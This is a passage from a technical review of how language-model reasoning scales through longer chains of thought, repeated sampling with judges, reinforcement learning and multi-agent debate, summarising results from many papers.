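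These results are about how many steps a problem needs, and they don't imply that longer reasoning is generally better. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) compared several chains written by the same model for the same question. On mathematics benchmarks, choosing the shortest chain raised accuracy by 2.2 to 15.7 percentage points over a random choice, and choosing the longest generally lowered it. An unusually long chain is often a sign that the model's reasoning has gone wrong. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) found that writing out steps helped on serial benchmarks but not on tasks in TC0. It also cites an analysis of more than 100 papers in which chains of thought helped mainly with mathematics and symbolic reasoning.

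Liu and colleagues hypothesize more broadly that for many important problems in reasoning, decision making and physical simulation, more parallel computation isn't enough and progress requires more sequential steps. They call a problem "inherently serial" if no circuit of reasonable size can solve it with a depth that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the input's length.

One of Liu and colleagues' examples is Rule 110, a row of cells that are each on or off. Eight rules determine each cell's next state from its own state and those of its two neighbours. Rule 110 can carry out any computation, so there is probably no general way to find the thousandth row without working through the rows before it. The same is true of colliding billiard balls, which can also act as a computer. Liu and colleagues also list answering mathematical questions, which is more speculative. They grant that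 most of the cases people meet in practice may have parallel shortcuts, and that an approximate answer may be good enough.

### What is proven and what is conjectured

Most of these limits depend on unproven conjectures. The circuit argument about voting assumes that some problem solvable with very little memory (the class L) lies outside TC0. Liu and colleagues assume that some problems in P are inherently serial. Results on state tracking usually assume that TC0 is smaller than the class NC1, an assumption that *On the Reasoning Abilities of Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) describes as widely accepted. Few complexity theorists doubt these conjectures, but if TC0 turned out to contain all of P, the circuit argument against voting would fail.

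*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) proves, without relying on a conjecture, a limit on transformers that must apply several functions in a row, each to the result of the last. A transformer with L layers can't apply L functions this way if the product of its number of attention heads, its width and its numerical precision is at most n^(1/2^(4L)), where n measures the size of the problem. With two layers, the exponent is 1/256, so even if the product were only 2, n would have to be at least about 10^77 for the theorem to apply. The theorem therefore doesn't directly apply to any question that anyone will ask a model. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) had earlier proved a similar limit for a single attention layer, but needed a conjecture for deeper models.

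### Agents that each see part of the input

Voters work separately, each on the whole problem. *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues, 2025) analyses agents that instead see different parts of the input and send each other messages, and finds that the benefit depends on the task. In the table, w is the number of agents, and the formulas omit constant factors.

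| Task | Time needed | Messages needed |
|---|---|---|
| Finding one entry in a long list | fixed | fixed |
| Tracking a state through N changes | N/w + log w | w |
| Following a chain of k facts | k | k |

In the first task, splitting lets the group handle a list too long for one agent to read, with almost no overhead. In the second, it also saves time. To find out whether 1,024 coin flips contain an odd number of heads, 32 agents can each check 32 flips and then combine their results in pairs over five rounds. This takes about 37 steps in a row instead of 1,024. The third task involves questions such as "Who is the boss of the friend of George?" If different agents hold the relevant facts, no agent can look up the boss until one has found the friend. Extra agents may therefore save no time, and each link in the chain may require a message.

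Splitting a computation among agents never reduces the total work by more than a constant factor, because, as Rizvi-Martel and colleagues prove, one agent can imitate the whole group by playing each member in turn. In this theory, a communicating group can solve more problems than a member that must stop after a few steps, but no more than a single agent that can do as much total work as the group and refer back to all of it.

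Passing on partial results can also work far better than voting. One example is deciding whether the number of heads in N coin flips is odd. If each agent sees every flip but may write only about log N tokens, an error-free majority vote needs a number of agents that grows almost exponentially with a power of N. If agents pass on partial results, N agents and about log N steps are enough. The proof relies on no unproven conjecture, but it applies to a simplified transformer in which each attention head looks at a single position. An ordinary TC0 circuit can solve this problem without any chain of thought. In experiments with Llama models from 2024, passing partial results up a tree beat a vote among eight agents, especially on long inputs.

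A single model can also take a shortcut by combining partial results. Masked diffusion models fill in many tokens at each step, and the paper on them shows that they can track states in a number of steps proportional to log N, while an ordinary chain of thought needs a number proportional to N.

When agents pass on their results, they also pass on their mistakes. In the coin-flip problem, the final answer is wrong whenever an odd number of the agents' calculations are wrong. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues show that this happens with probability (1 − (1 − 2ε)^M)/2 for M independent calculations that each fail with probability ε. A hundred calculations that are each 99 per cent reliable therefore produce a wrong final answer 43 per cent of the time.

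Agents also have to send the right information. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, give the example of one agent that knows which of two connectors a customer ordered and another that knows which one the shop delivered. If both types are equally likely, each agent correctly reports a 50 per cent chance that the order and delivery match, and pooling those reports doesn't help them determine whether they do. They can find out by telling each other the connector types. Votes and probability estimates can both lose information this way because they contain only each member's conclusion.

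Two agents can often communicate far less if the one that needs information asks for it first. Suppose one agent holds 1,024 yes/no entries and another needs one of them. If the first agent doesn't know which one, it must send about 1,024 bits to be reliable. If the second agent asks, the question takes ten bits and the answer one. Chu and Shen found that language models didn't always benefit from this. Gemma-4-E4B-it, a small Google model, left out the question in 32 of 50 exchanges.

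When agents work in a chain, they can save time by streaming, which means passing on each step as soon as it is ready. In *Streaming Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) calculate that streaming makes a chain of A agents with S steps each at most AS/(S + A − 1) times as fast as when each agent waits for the previous one to finish. For 64 agents with 64 steps each, the limit is about 32, and they measured a speed-up of 26.9. Streaming also improved accuracy when the early steps were sound, but when the researchers corrupted only the early steps, it scored 36 percentage points below waiting.

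### Relays and shared memory

The million people can solve the pointer-chasing example quickly if they communicate. Suppose they share the table and each looks after one row. In the first round, everyone looks up where two moves from their row lead, and they all replace their entries with the results. In the second round, they do the same with the new table, so each entry now covers four moves. After ten rounds, row 1 shows where 1,024 moves lead. This takes ten million updates instead of 1,024 lookups, but only ten rounds. The maze task has a similar fast parallel method, so voters fail at it even though it isn't inherently serial. Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for Rule 110, but a group can still compute it one row after another, with each member building on the others' results.

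Workers in such a relay can be very simple. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains how a transformer with an unlimited chain of thought can imitate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The transformer writes the machine's state and memory contents into the tokens, then carries out one small step at a time. The argument also holds if a thousand copies each write part of the chain, provided each can read what it needs from the earlier parts. In principle, simple workers with enough shared memory can carry out any algorithm, including ones with far more steps than a single worker could complete.

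The number of steps this takes depends on how the agent can access its memory. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) shows that an agent that can jump to any row follows 1,024 pointers in 1,024 reads. An agent that has to scroll through a million-row table, and reads only rows that an earlier entry has pointed to, needs at least 12 million moves on average.

Longer chains need only slightly more model calls per step to stay reliable. Zhao and colleagues study a chain of n steps in which nothing later reveals a wrong step. Without a checker, the total number of model calls must grow as (n/γ²) log(n/δ), where γ is the edge at each step and δ is the acceptable chance that the whole chain fails. If each step is a choice between two options, the edge is 0.1 and δ is 1 per cent, then by the same bound as for repeated comparisons by a judge, about 576 votes per step are enough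 for 1,000 steps, and about 691 for 10,000. But if the model is consistently wrong on even one step, the whole chain fails.

The proofs that simple workers can carry out any algorithm assume that someone already has the algorithm. In the pointer example, the workers only look things up and copy them, but someone first had to think of doubling the moves. Experiments are needed to find out whether real models can reliably follow a method that none of them understands. One general method for finding proofs, writing out every possible string of symbols and checking each one, needs no insight. Simple workers could do this, but an alphabet of 30 symbols already gives about 10^148 strings of length 100.

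## Experiments in which one model makes many attempts and the best is selected

A language model's attempts are far from random strings, so sampling many of them can succeed where trying every possible string would be hopeless. If each independent attempt has probability p of solving a problem, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, called coverage, is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With a 1 per cent chance per attempt, coverage reaches about 95 per cent after 300 attempts. If p is zero, coverage remains zero however many attempts the model makes.

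The chance of getting a right answer is the coverage (the chance that at least one attempt is right) multiplied by the chance that the selector then picks a right one. In experiments since 2022, coverage has been fairly easy to raise, but the selector's accuracy has been much harder to improve.

### How coverage grows

In 2022, Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced self-consistency, which takes a vote among samples from one model. *More Agents Is All You Need* (2024) tested the method with more samples and found that a vote among 15 samples from Llama2-13B was about as accurate as Llama2-70B, a model more than five times its size.

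In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) sampled up to 10,000 attempts per problem and measured coverage separately from selection. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults, the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9 per cent of tasks with one attempt and 56 per cent with 250. The best system at the time solved 43 per cent with one attempt. On competitive programming problems, the small Google model Gemma-2B solved 0.02 per cent with one attempt and 7.1 per cent with 10,000.

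Repeated attempts could also save money. Five attempts by the DeepSeek model solved 29.6 per cent of the SWE-bench Lite tasks, more than one attempt by GPT-4o (24.0 per cent) or Claude 3.5 Sonnet (26.7 per cent), at less than a third of the price. With equal computation, Llama-3-8B had higher coverage than Llama-3-70B on three sets of mathematics problems, but the larger model almost always did better on competitive programming.

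*Large Language Monkeys* reports that Pythia-160M, a tiny model, solved 0.27 per cent of the problems in MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, with one attempt at each and 57 per cent with 10,000. This is one of the paper's most striking results but also one of its least convincing, because part of the gain is probably luck. Many of the answers are small whole numbers, and 10,000 guesses will hit a lot of them. Guessing doesn't work for programming problems, and no Pythia model solved any of those in 10,000 attempts, not even one 75 times larger than Pythia-160M. Brown and colleagues suspect that the Pythia models had seen too little code in training.

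A model's average success rate is a poor guide to how fast its coverage will grow. Llama-3-8B-Instruct gets MATH problems right 27 per cent of the time. If every problem were equally hard for it, ten attempts would give 96 per cent coverage. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, uses its success rates on individual problems to calculate that coverage would be only 61 per cent, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. A problem with a success rate of one in 1,000 needs about ten times as many attempts as one with a rate of one in 100. Coverage therefore often rises by a similar amount each time the number of attempts grows tenfold.

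Adding a second model may help little. Iyengar found a correlation of 0.80 between the success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B on individual problems, so the two models mostly fail on the same problems.

### Where voting stops helping

Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage on MATH, the share of problems it answered correctly at least once, rose from 82.9 per cent with 100 attempts to 98.4 per cent with 10,000. Brown and colleagues tried to pick out the right answers by majority vote and with reward models, which are models trained to score answers. The method that improved most over this range went from 40.5 to 41.4 per cent. Even with 10,000 attempts, these methods failed to select a right answer for most of the problems the model had solved at least once.

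*Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (2024) found that accuracy can rise and then fall as the number of votes grows, as in the earlier example with easier and harder questions. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) gives upper and lower limits on what voting can add to yes/no decisions, based on a model's accuracy and on how strongly its repeated answers to a question are correlated. In the extreme case, a model is always right or always wrong on each question, and voting adds nothing, whatever the model's accuracy.

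Voting also depends on counting equivalent answers as the same. In *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026), an agent proposed several next actions at each step of a web task and took the most common one. On one set of tasks, its success rate fell from 22.6 per cent with one proposal per step to 15.1 per cent with twenty, probably because proposals for the same action were worded differently and split the vote.

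### What a judge needs

In *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, Sunkaraneni and colleagues work out when an imperfect judge can do better than this. They require coverage and what they call identifiability, meaning that some evidence separates good answers from bad ones.

More attempts don't supply that evidence. In the proof, a model proposes each of M options equally often. One option is bad and the rest are good, but the selector has no information about which one is bad. With M = 100, 99 per cent of the attempts are good. But a million more attempts wouldn't help the selector choose between option 12 and option 57, because the attempts would look the same whichever of the two was bad.

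The evidence has to come from another source, such as running a program, checking a proof or querying a model that has some information about the task. This evidence can be weak, because repeated independent comparisons amplify even a small edge σ.

Sunkaraneni and colleagues combine these comparisons with critics, which look at one candidate at a time. In the simplest version, a critic never rejects a good candidate and rejects a bad one with probability at least β. If the model makes k attempts, m critics look at each and the judge compares each surviving pair r times, the chance of failure is at most

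B + R + k²(1 − β)^m e^(−2rσ²).

B is the blind-spot floor, the share of cases in which the model has no chance of producing a good answer. R is the chance that a good answer was possible but didn't turn up in k attempts, and it shrinks towards zero as k grows. The last term is the chance of picking wrongly. With eight attempts, five critics with β = 0.3 and a judge with σ = 0.2, 89 comparisons per pair bring the last term below 1 per cent. More judging does not reduce B. If the solution takes L steps and the procedure runs at each step, the bound is L times as large.

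In practice, critics sometimes reject good answers, so adding critics also raises the risk of rejecting the only good candidate. A quick check on finished answers also may not help with unfinished ones. Sunkaraneni and colleagues prove that even when complete solutions are easy to check, telling whether a partial solution can still lead to one can be NP-complete, and so probably infeasible in general.

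### How well judging works in practice

The table gives their main results. GSM-Plus contains school-level word problems, LiveCodeBench has programming problems, and miniF2F-hard has theorems to prove formally. The "simple rule" needs no judging model.

| Task and number of attempts | One attempt | Simple rule | Judging model | At least one correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 8 | 67.0% | 70.0% (repair most like the others) | 76.4% | 79.0% |
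| MATH, levels 4–5, 8 | 48.8% | 58.6% (vote) | 71.2% | 75.0% |
| GSM-Plus, 8 | 49.1% | 66.9% (vote) | 75.5% | 83.6% |
| LiveCodeBench, 5 | 70.2% | 75.2% (public tests) | 75.2% | 81.0% |
| miniF2F-hard, 5 | 19.5% | – | 25.0% | 32.3% |

On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.4 nano chose among eight of its own repairs for each task and gained 9.4 of the 12 percentage points that perfect selection would have added. The system failed 118 tasks, and 105 of these (89 per cent) had no correct repair among the eight, so perfect selection could have solved only 13 more. Doubling the attempts to sixteen raised the share of tasks with at least one correct repair only from 79.0 to 79.2 per cent.

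The procedure cost a little over a dollar per task. Sunkaraneni and colleagues cite a published result for Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, of 76.4 per cent at $1.05 per task. They caution that the comparison isn't controlled, but it suggests that many attempts by a weaker model substituted for a stronger model at roughly the same price.

SWE-bench Verified has known flaws, which make it hard to count the tasks a model cannot solve. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that models often failed and reported in February 2026 that at least 59.4 per cent of them, or about 82, had tests that reject correct repairs. The model may therefore have solved many of the 105 tasks counted as having no correct repair. OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training, which would make coverage look better than it is.

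The largest apparent gain from judging, on MATH, depended on a lot of extra computation. A 3-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-3B, wrote the attempts, and Qwen3-1.7B, a smaller but newer model, judged them. Judging used 98 per cent of all the tokens. The same number of tokens could have produced about 400 attempts instead of eight. The judge may also have been able to solve many of the problems itself, in which case some of the gain came from its own mathematical ability rather than from selection.

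On miniF2F-hard, the judge had no access to Lean, the program that checks the proofs. Lean would have identified a correct proof whenever there was one, raising the score to 32.3 per cent. The judge's gain over a single attempt was nine theorems out of 164, which Sunkaraneni and colleagues call suggestive (p = 0.064).

The best-controlled test of identifiability kept the attempts fixed and changed only the information given to the judge. The judge chose among the same repairs by Qwen3.6-27B twice, first with only the repairs and the description of the fault, then also with access to the rest of the code. Its edge σ rose from 0.04 to 0.09, and the share of tasks solved rose from 67.0 to 69.6 per cent. Coverage was 79.2 per cent both times, so the improvement came entirely from the additional information.

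The score also depends on how the judge is asked to evaluate the answers. On GSM-Plus, judging the eight answers one at a time scored 62.8 per cent, below a plain majority vote, because several answers tied for the top mark in 93 per cent of cases. Comparing the answers in pairs scored 75.5 per cent.

Repeating each comparison with the same judge soon stopped helping. On SWE-bench Verified without critics, one comparison per pair of repairs gave a score of 75.5 per cent, three gave 76.2 and fifteen gave 75.9. If the judge did better than chance on every pair and its votes were independent, the score should have kept rising towards 79.0. The measured σ is an average over many pairs, so a judge can have a good average and still be consistently wrong about some pairs.

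Selection lowers the success rate when the judge is wrong often enough. On CommonGen, where the task is to write a text that uses certain required concepts, comparing candidates in pairs lowered the success rate from 80.5 to 73.0 per cent. On Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks, the judges raised success from 59.5 to 99.0 per cent, but a simple program that tests whether a plan works did equally well and used less than a sixth of the tokens.

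### Checks that accept wrong answers

Proof checkers accept only valid proofs, but most other checks let some wrong answers through. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) points out that more computation can't fix this, because a wrong answer that passes the check looks the same as a right one.

Iyengar gives a formula for the effect of accepting wrong answers. If the model is right with probability p, and the check accepts all right answers and a fraction f of wrong ones, then a random accepted answer is right with probability p / (p + f(1 − p)). The success rate cannot exceed this, however many attempts the model makes.

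If a check wrongly accepts one wrong answer in 20 and the model is right half the time, the ceiling on accuracy is 95 per cent. If the model is right one time in 100, the ceiling falls to 17 per cent, even though 300 attempts would almost always include a right answer. Raising it to 91 per cent would require a check that accepts only one wrong answer in 1,000. Weaker models therefore need stricter checks, which is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to get strong reasoning from very weak models.

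More judges don't necessarily make a stricter check. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems were accepted by at least six of eight judging models. In cases like this, a majority vote can be worse than a single judge. For example, suppose half the answers are right, and 90 per cent of judges accept each of these. Of the wrong answers, 40 per cent are plausible, and 60 per cent of judges accept each of those. No judge accepts the rest. An answer that a single judge accepts is right 79 per cent of the time. A large panel voting by majority accepts all the right answers but also all the plausible wrong ones, so an answer it accepts is right only 71 per cent of the time. Iyengar observed this effect on the mathematics problems but not on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

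On three sets of programming problems, Iyengar confirmed an earlier finding that incorrect programs are more likely to pass the tests when a stronger model wrote them.

### Does reinforcement learning extend what a model can solve?

Training can make a model regularly solve problems it used to solve only rarely. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts a problem several times, an automatic check marks each attempt right or wrong, and training makes the right ones more likely. Developers have used this method to produce reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. Researchers disagree about whether the trained model can solve any problem that the original, or base, model couldn't have solved with enough attempts.

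*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. In one training run, the success rate on a single attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

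The base models could have succeeded through lucky guesses, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the models' rarest correct answers. They looked at 25 school-level word problems that the base model had solved in fewer than 5 per cent of its attempts, and found at least one sound chain of thought for 24 of them. The base models were also already likely to write the solutions that the trained models produced.

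Several later papers report similar results. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), training a 14-billion-parameter model raised its success rate on a single attempt by 2.1 percentage points but lowered the share of problems it solved at least once in 64 attempts from 66.7 to 63.3 per cent.

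But total coverage can fall even when a model learns to solve new problems. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) counted gains and losses separately and found that, after standard training, the model could no longer solve 6.3 per cent of the problems that the base model could solve, but newly solved 5.4 per cent.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, explain why the losses are so large. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, 256 attempts are almost certain to include a success. More training on that problem can't improve coverage, but it still makes the model's answers more alike, which hurts its performance on other problems. They also found that some problems the base model had failed 256 times became solvable during training, although more problems went from solvable to unsolvable.

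When Chen and colleagues trained a model only on problems with no success in eight attempts, coverage rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. This is surprising because failed attempts offer nothing to imitate. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives this as the reason standard training can't get past the base model's limits. Chen and colleagues got around it by penalising the failed attempts, which pushes the model to try something else.

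The gains were small, however. A refined version of their method raised the coverage of 256 attempts by at most 0.4 percentage points on three of four benchmarks. On the fourth, the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, coverage rose from 53.3 to 63.3 per cent, but this was only three more of the 30 problems. Some abilities that seem new may also have been present already, because a model with a one in 1,000 chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 77 per cent chance of failing all 256.

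*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) provides the best evidence that training can enable a model to solve problems it previously could not. A 4-billion-parameter model solved none of the problems in one family of programming puzzles, even with 128 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning in stages, it solved all of them.

Training in stages can make such a difference because the chance of a complete solution depends on getting every step right. If a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each right one time in ten, it will produce a complete solution about once in ten billion attempts. Training that rewards only complete solutions will almost never have one to reward. But if training first rewards partial progress until the model gets each step right nine times in ten, 35 per cent of its attempts will be complete solutions. The base model also had some chance of solving the problem, but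 it was too small to detect with any feasible number of independent attempts.

This also weakens a theoretical argument for scepticism. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), an overview of the field, notes that standard training can't produce an output to which the base model gave zero probability. But a language model normally gives every string of text at least a tiny probability, so the limit excludes very little. The overview concludes that the practical limits of training depend on the base model, the task and the length of training.

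Outside help can also expand the range of problems a model can solve. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on the written reasoning of a stronger one had higher coverage than its base model at every number of attempts. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) used a teacher to guide training on 128 problems that the model couldn't solve, and coverage on AIME problems improved at every number of attempts up to 256. The new ability may come largely from the teacher, so these cases provide little evidence of what weak models can achieve by themselves. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) lists stronger teachers, graded sequences of problems, search and tool use among the ways to add coverage that the base model lacks.

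Qu (2026) argues in *Primitives and Paths* that the dispute has no general answer, because the effect of training depends on what the base model can already do. If the base model sometimes produces complete solutions, training makes them more frequent. If it has all the necessary skills but rarely combines them, training may teach it to do so, as in earlier experiments where models learned to apply two known functions in a row. If it lacks some of the skills, it must first learn them, probably from other data.

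Qu tested this on artificial tasks with three small models. Some could reliably carry out each individual step but still didn't improve, because they never produced a complete solution during training. After they were given a modest number of worked examples of combining the steps, the same kind of training led to large gains. This fits most of the conflicting results, although small models on artificial tasks are weak evidence about the largest models.

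### Reliability gains and possible reach gains

Selection by itself only makes a model more reliable, because the selector can only pick answers that the model wrote. The gains can still be large enough to look like a new ability. Anyone who ran Gemma-2B a hundred times on a programming problem would probably conclude that the model couldn't solve it, but with 10,000 attempts per problem, it produced a correct solution to about one problem in fourteen.

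How much extra attempts help depends mainly on how easily the results can be checked. Brown and colleagues note that AlphaCode, a system for competitive programming, was still improving at a million samples per problem. Programs are easy to test. On mathematics problems without a checker, their selection methods levelled off after about a hundred attempts. Using models as judges can extend the gains to tasks without a mechanical check, but so far mostly on problems with definite answers and with models that already succeed in a good share of their attempts. Checking a choice of what to research next may take months, so nobody can do it for 10,000 proposals.

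The puzzle result in *RL Grokking Recipe* is the best candidate for a gain in reach, although 128 failed attempts at a problem are weak evidence that a model can't solve it. The result also depended on an automatic check, and the ability ended up in one retrained model. The attempts helped because the model learned from each round before starting the next, which can't happen when copies of a model that is no longer being trained run in parallel.

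## Experiments in which agents communicate with each other

When agents exchange messages while they work, one agent's partial result or objection can lead another to an answer that neither would have reached alone. Most controlled comparisons have found that communication adds little or nothing to accuracy, but some have found large gains.

Researchers mostly use four arrangements. In the first, agents debate, usually for two or three rounds. In the second, agents work in a chain, and each reads what the previous ones wrote and continues from there. In the third, a central coordinator splits up the task, checks what the workers return and combines it. In the fourth, agents work without communicating, and a final step merges their output.

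### Debate and voting

Yilun Du and colleagues proposed debate between language models in 2023, in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. They had several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers, and then revise their own. They reported that this made the answers more accurate.

But in the tests reported in *Debate or Vote* (Choi et al., 2025), a plain vote on the debaters' opening answers scored about three points higher on average than the finished debate.

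Discussion can lower accuracy because agents abandon right answers as well as wrong ones. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi models this by supposing that, in each round, a wrong agent becomes right with probability u and a right agent becomes wrong with probability v. If these probabilities stay constant, accuracy moves towards u/(u + v), wherever it started. For example, if 30 per cent of the wrong agents become right in each round and 10 per cent of the right ones become wrong, accuracy moves towards 75 per cent. A group that starts at 50 per cent improves, while one that starts at 90 per cent gets worse. Real debates are less regular, since the chance that an agent switches probably depends on how many others disagree with it.

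A fair comparison also needs a vote over more samples than the number of answers the debaters write, because debaters use tokens for reading as well as writing. If K agents debate for T rounds and each reads the others' latest answers, the debate uses as many tokens as KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r separate samples, where r is the answer's share of the tokens in one sample and the question makes up the rest. Five agents debating for three rounds with r = 0.2 use as many tokens as 23 samples.

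Sajjadi Mohammadabadi ran this comparison with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on 250 questions from MMLU-Pro. The debate scored 56.7 per cent, and a vote among 16 samples scored 58.1 per cent with 29 per cent fewer tokens. The difference is well within the margin of error, so the test shows only that debate had no large advantage. The debaters agreed unanimously on a wrong answer for 16.4 per cent of the questions, compared with 2.4 per cent for five separate samples. Agreement among debaters was therefore much weaker evidence that an answer was right than agreement among separate samples.

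### How many independent answers a team gives

Bertalanič and Fortuna investigated how quickly a team runs out of independent answers as it grows. Their effective team size, N_eff, depends on the correlation ρ between members, and this correlation may change with the number of members, N. They assume that ρ = cN^(−β), which gives

N_eff/N = 1 / (1 + c(N − 1)N^(−β)).

They name this law after Maximilien Ringelmann, whose work on human labour showed that people in larger groups each contribute less. The constant c sets the overall level of correlation, and β determines how quickly it falls as the team grows. There are three regimes:

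- If β is 0, the correlation stays the same and the effective size can't exceed 1/c. With c = 0.85, the limit is about 1.2, however many agents join.
- If β is between 0 and 1, the effective size keeps growing, but more and more slowly. With β = 0.25, doubling it eventually takes about 16 times as many agents.
- If β is 1 or more, the effective size grows in proportion to the number of agents.

Bertalanič and Fortuna tested teams of up to 30 copies of Qwen2.5-7B on two sets of multiple-choice questions, MMLU-Hard and GPQA Diamond, and on GSM-Hard, a set of word problems with numerical answers. Each copy first answered alone and then revised its answer twice. In the debates, it read the other copies' answers before each revision. In one control, it saw only its own previous answer, presented as if a peer had written it. In another control, it read answers to unrelated questions, matched in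 length to the debate messages.

The table gives the effective number of answers from thirty agents, calculated from the fitted values of c and β. This number measures variety, so it is 1 if all thirty agents give the same answer. The last column is for debates among equal numbers of Qwen, Llama and Ministral models.

| Questions | Debate | Own earlier answer | Irrelevant text | Debate, mixed models |
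|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Hard | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| GSM-Hard | 1.8 | 5.8 | 6.3 | 2.7 |

Thirty debating copies thus gave only about 1.2 to 1.8 independent answers. The low figures for multiple choice are less surprising because a question with four options can have at most four different answers. On MMLU-Hard, the copies also agreed almost completely before exchanging any messages. GSM-Hard is a better test because a wrong answer can be any number. Reading one another's answers on that test reduced the number of independent answers from about six to fewer than two.

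Less variety doesn't always mean lower accuracy. On GSM-Hard, a single copy was right about 10 per cent of the time. Debate raised this by 16.4 percentage points, and letting each copy reconsider its own answer raised it by 18.2. Most of the improvement seems to come from reconsidering the question rather than from reading what the other agents wrote. On all three sets of questions, debate and this kind of self-correction differed in accuracy by less than five points. Much of the extra variety without debate consisted of different wrong answers. When Bertalanič and Fortuna counted only whether each answer was right or wrong, the effective size on GSM-Hard reached a hard ceiling in every condition.

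The table doesn't quite support the paper's conclusion that only mixing different models raised the ceiling, because adding irrelevant text increased variety about as much as mixing models did on GPQA Diamond and much more on GSM-Hard. The mixed teams also had a β near zero, so they still had a ceiling, though a higher one.

The researchers also derived a rule for how fast a team converges. If an agent reads k peers in each round and adopts the most common answer with probability α for each peer that holds it, then after τ rounds disagreement falls to about (1 − α)^(kτ) of its initial level. Reading two peers for four rounds should therefore have about the same effect as reading four peers for two rounds. In the experiments, debates with the same kτ usually reached similar levels of agreement, although single-round debates fit the rule less well. Reading fewer peers thus delays convergence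 but does not prevent it, provided the agents talk for more rounds.

The law can predict the efficiency of large teams from data on small ones. When it was fitted to teams of two, three and five Qwen agents, it predicted the efficiency of teams of up to thirty with an average error of 5.5 per cent. For the other two model families, assuming a constant correlation gave almost as accurate predictions as the law, so the evidence for the law's exact form is weaker than its close fit suggests.

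Most of the models had only 7 to 8 billion parameters. The larger Qwen2.5-32B had even lower ceilings, and agreement was also strong in a check with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a light commercial model. Some of this agreement is harmless. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning mode on, answered 87.2 per cent of MMLU-Hard correctly on its own, so its copies mostly agreed because they were right.

*Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026), by Yingxuan Yang and colleagues, studies the same problem through the entropy of a team's answers and, according to Bertalanič and Fortuna, reaches a similar diagnosis. But more diverse errors don't guarantee a more accurate team. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi combined Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen2.5 7B, the correlation between correct answers fell by 0.175, while voting accuracy rose by only 0.3 percentage points.

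### Teams that use tools

Short questions may be a poor test of teamwork because they leave little work to divide. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) studied longer tasks in which agents search the web, read company filings or edit software. It compared a single agent with four kinds of team: independent workers, agents that debate, workers under a central coordinator, and a hybrid in which workers report to a coordinator but can also talk to each other. The comparison covered 260 configurations, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six benchmarks.

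All systems used the same tools and prompts and had matched budgets, so each member of a team could do less than an agent working alone. The percentages for teams in the table are changes relative to the single agent's success rate.

| Task | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% (debate) | −35% (independent) |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% (coordinator) |
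| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% (coordinator) | +57% (independent) |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% (independent) |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% (independent) |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% (debate) | −11% (independent) |

Averaged over all tasks and teams, the change was −0.3 per cent. The big gains came in financial analysis, where one agent could study the news and regulation, another the company's filings and a third its operations, before the coordinator combined their findings. An agent working alone had to do these things one after another and didn't search widely enough.

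Planning in Minecraft doesn't divide up like this. To make a diorite wall, a lone agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks of diorite into place and crafted the wall. In a coordinated team, one agent researched the recipe, another checked the inventory and a third crafted the wall. Only the crafting was necessary, and the messages took tokens that the agents could have used for reasoning.

The independent workers did worst on five of the six tasks. This is weak evidence about voting, because Kim and colleagues joined the workers' outputs without comparing them or counting votes, so nothing removed the mistakes.

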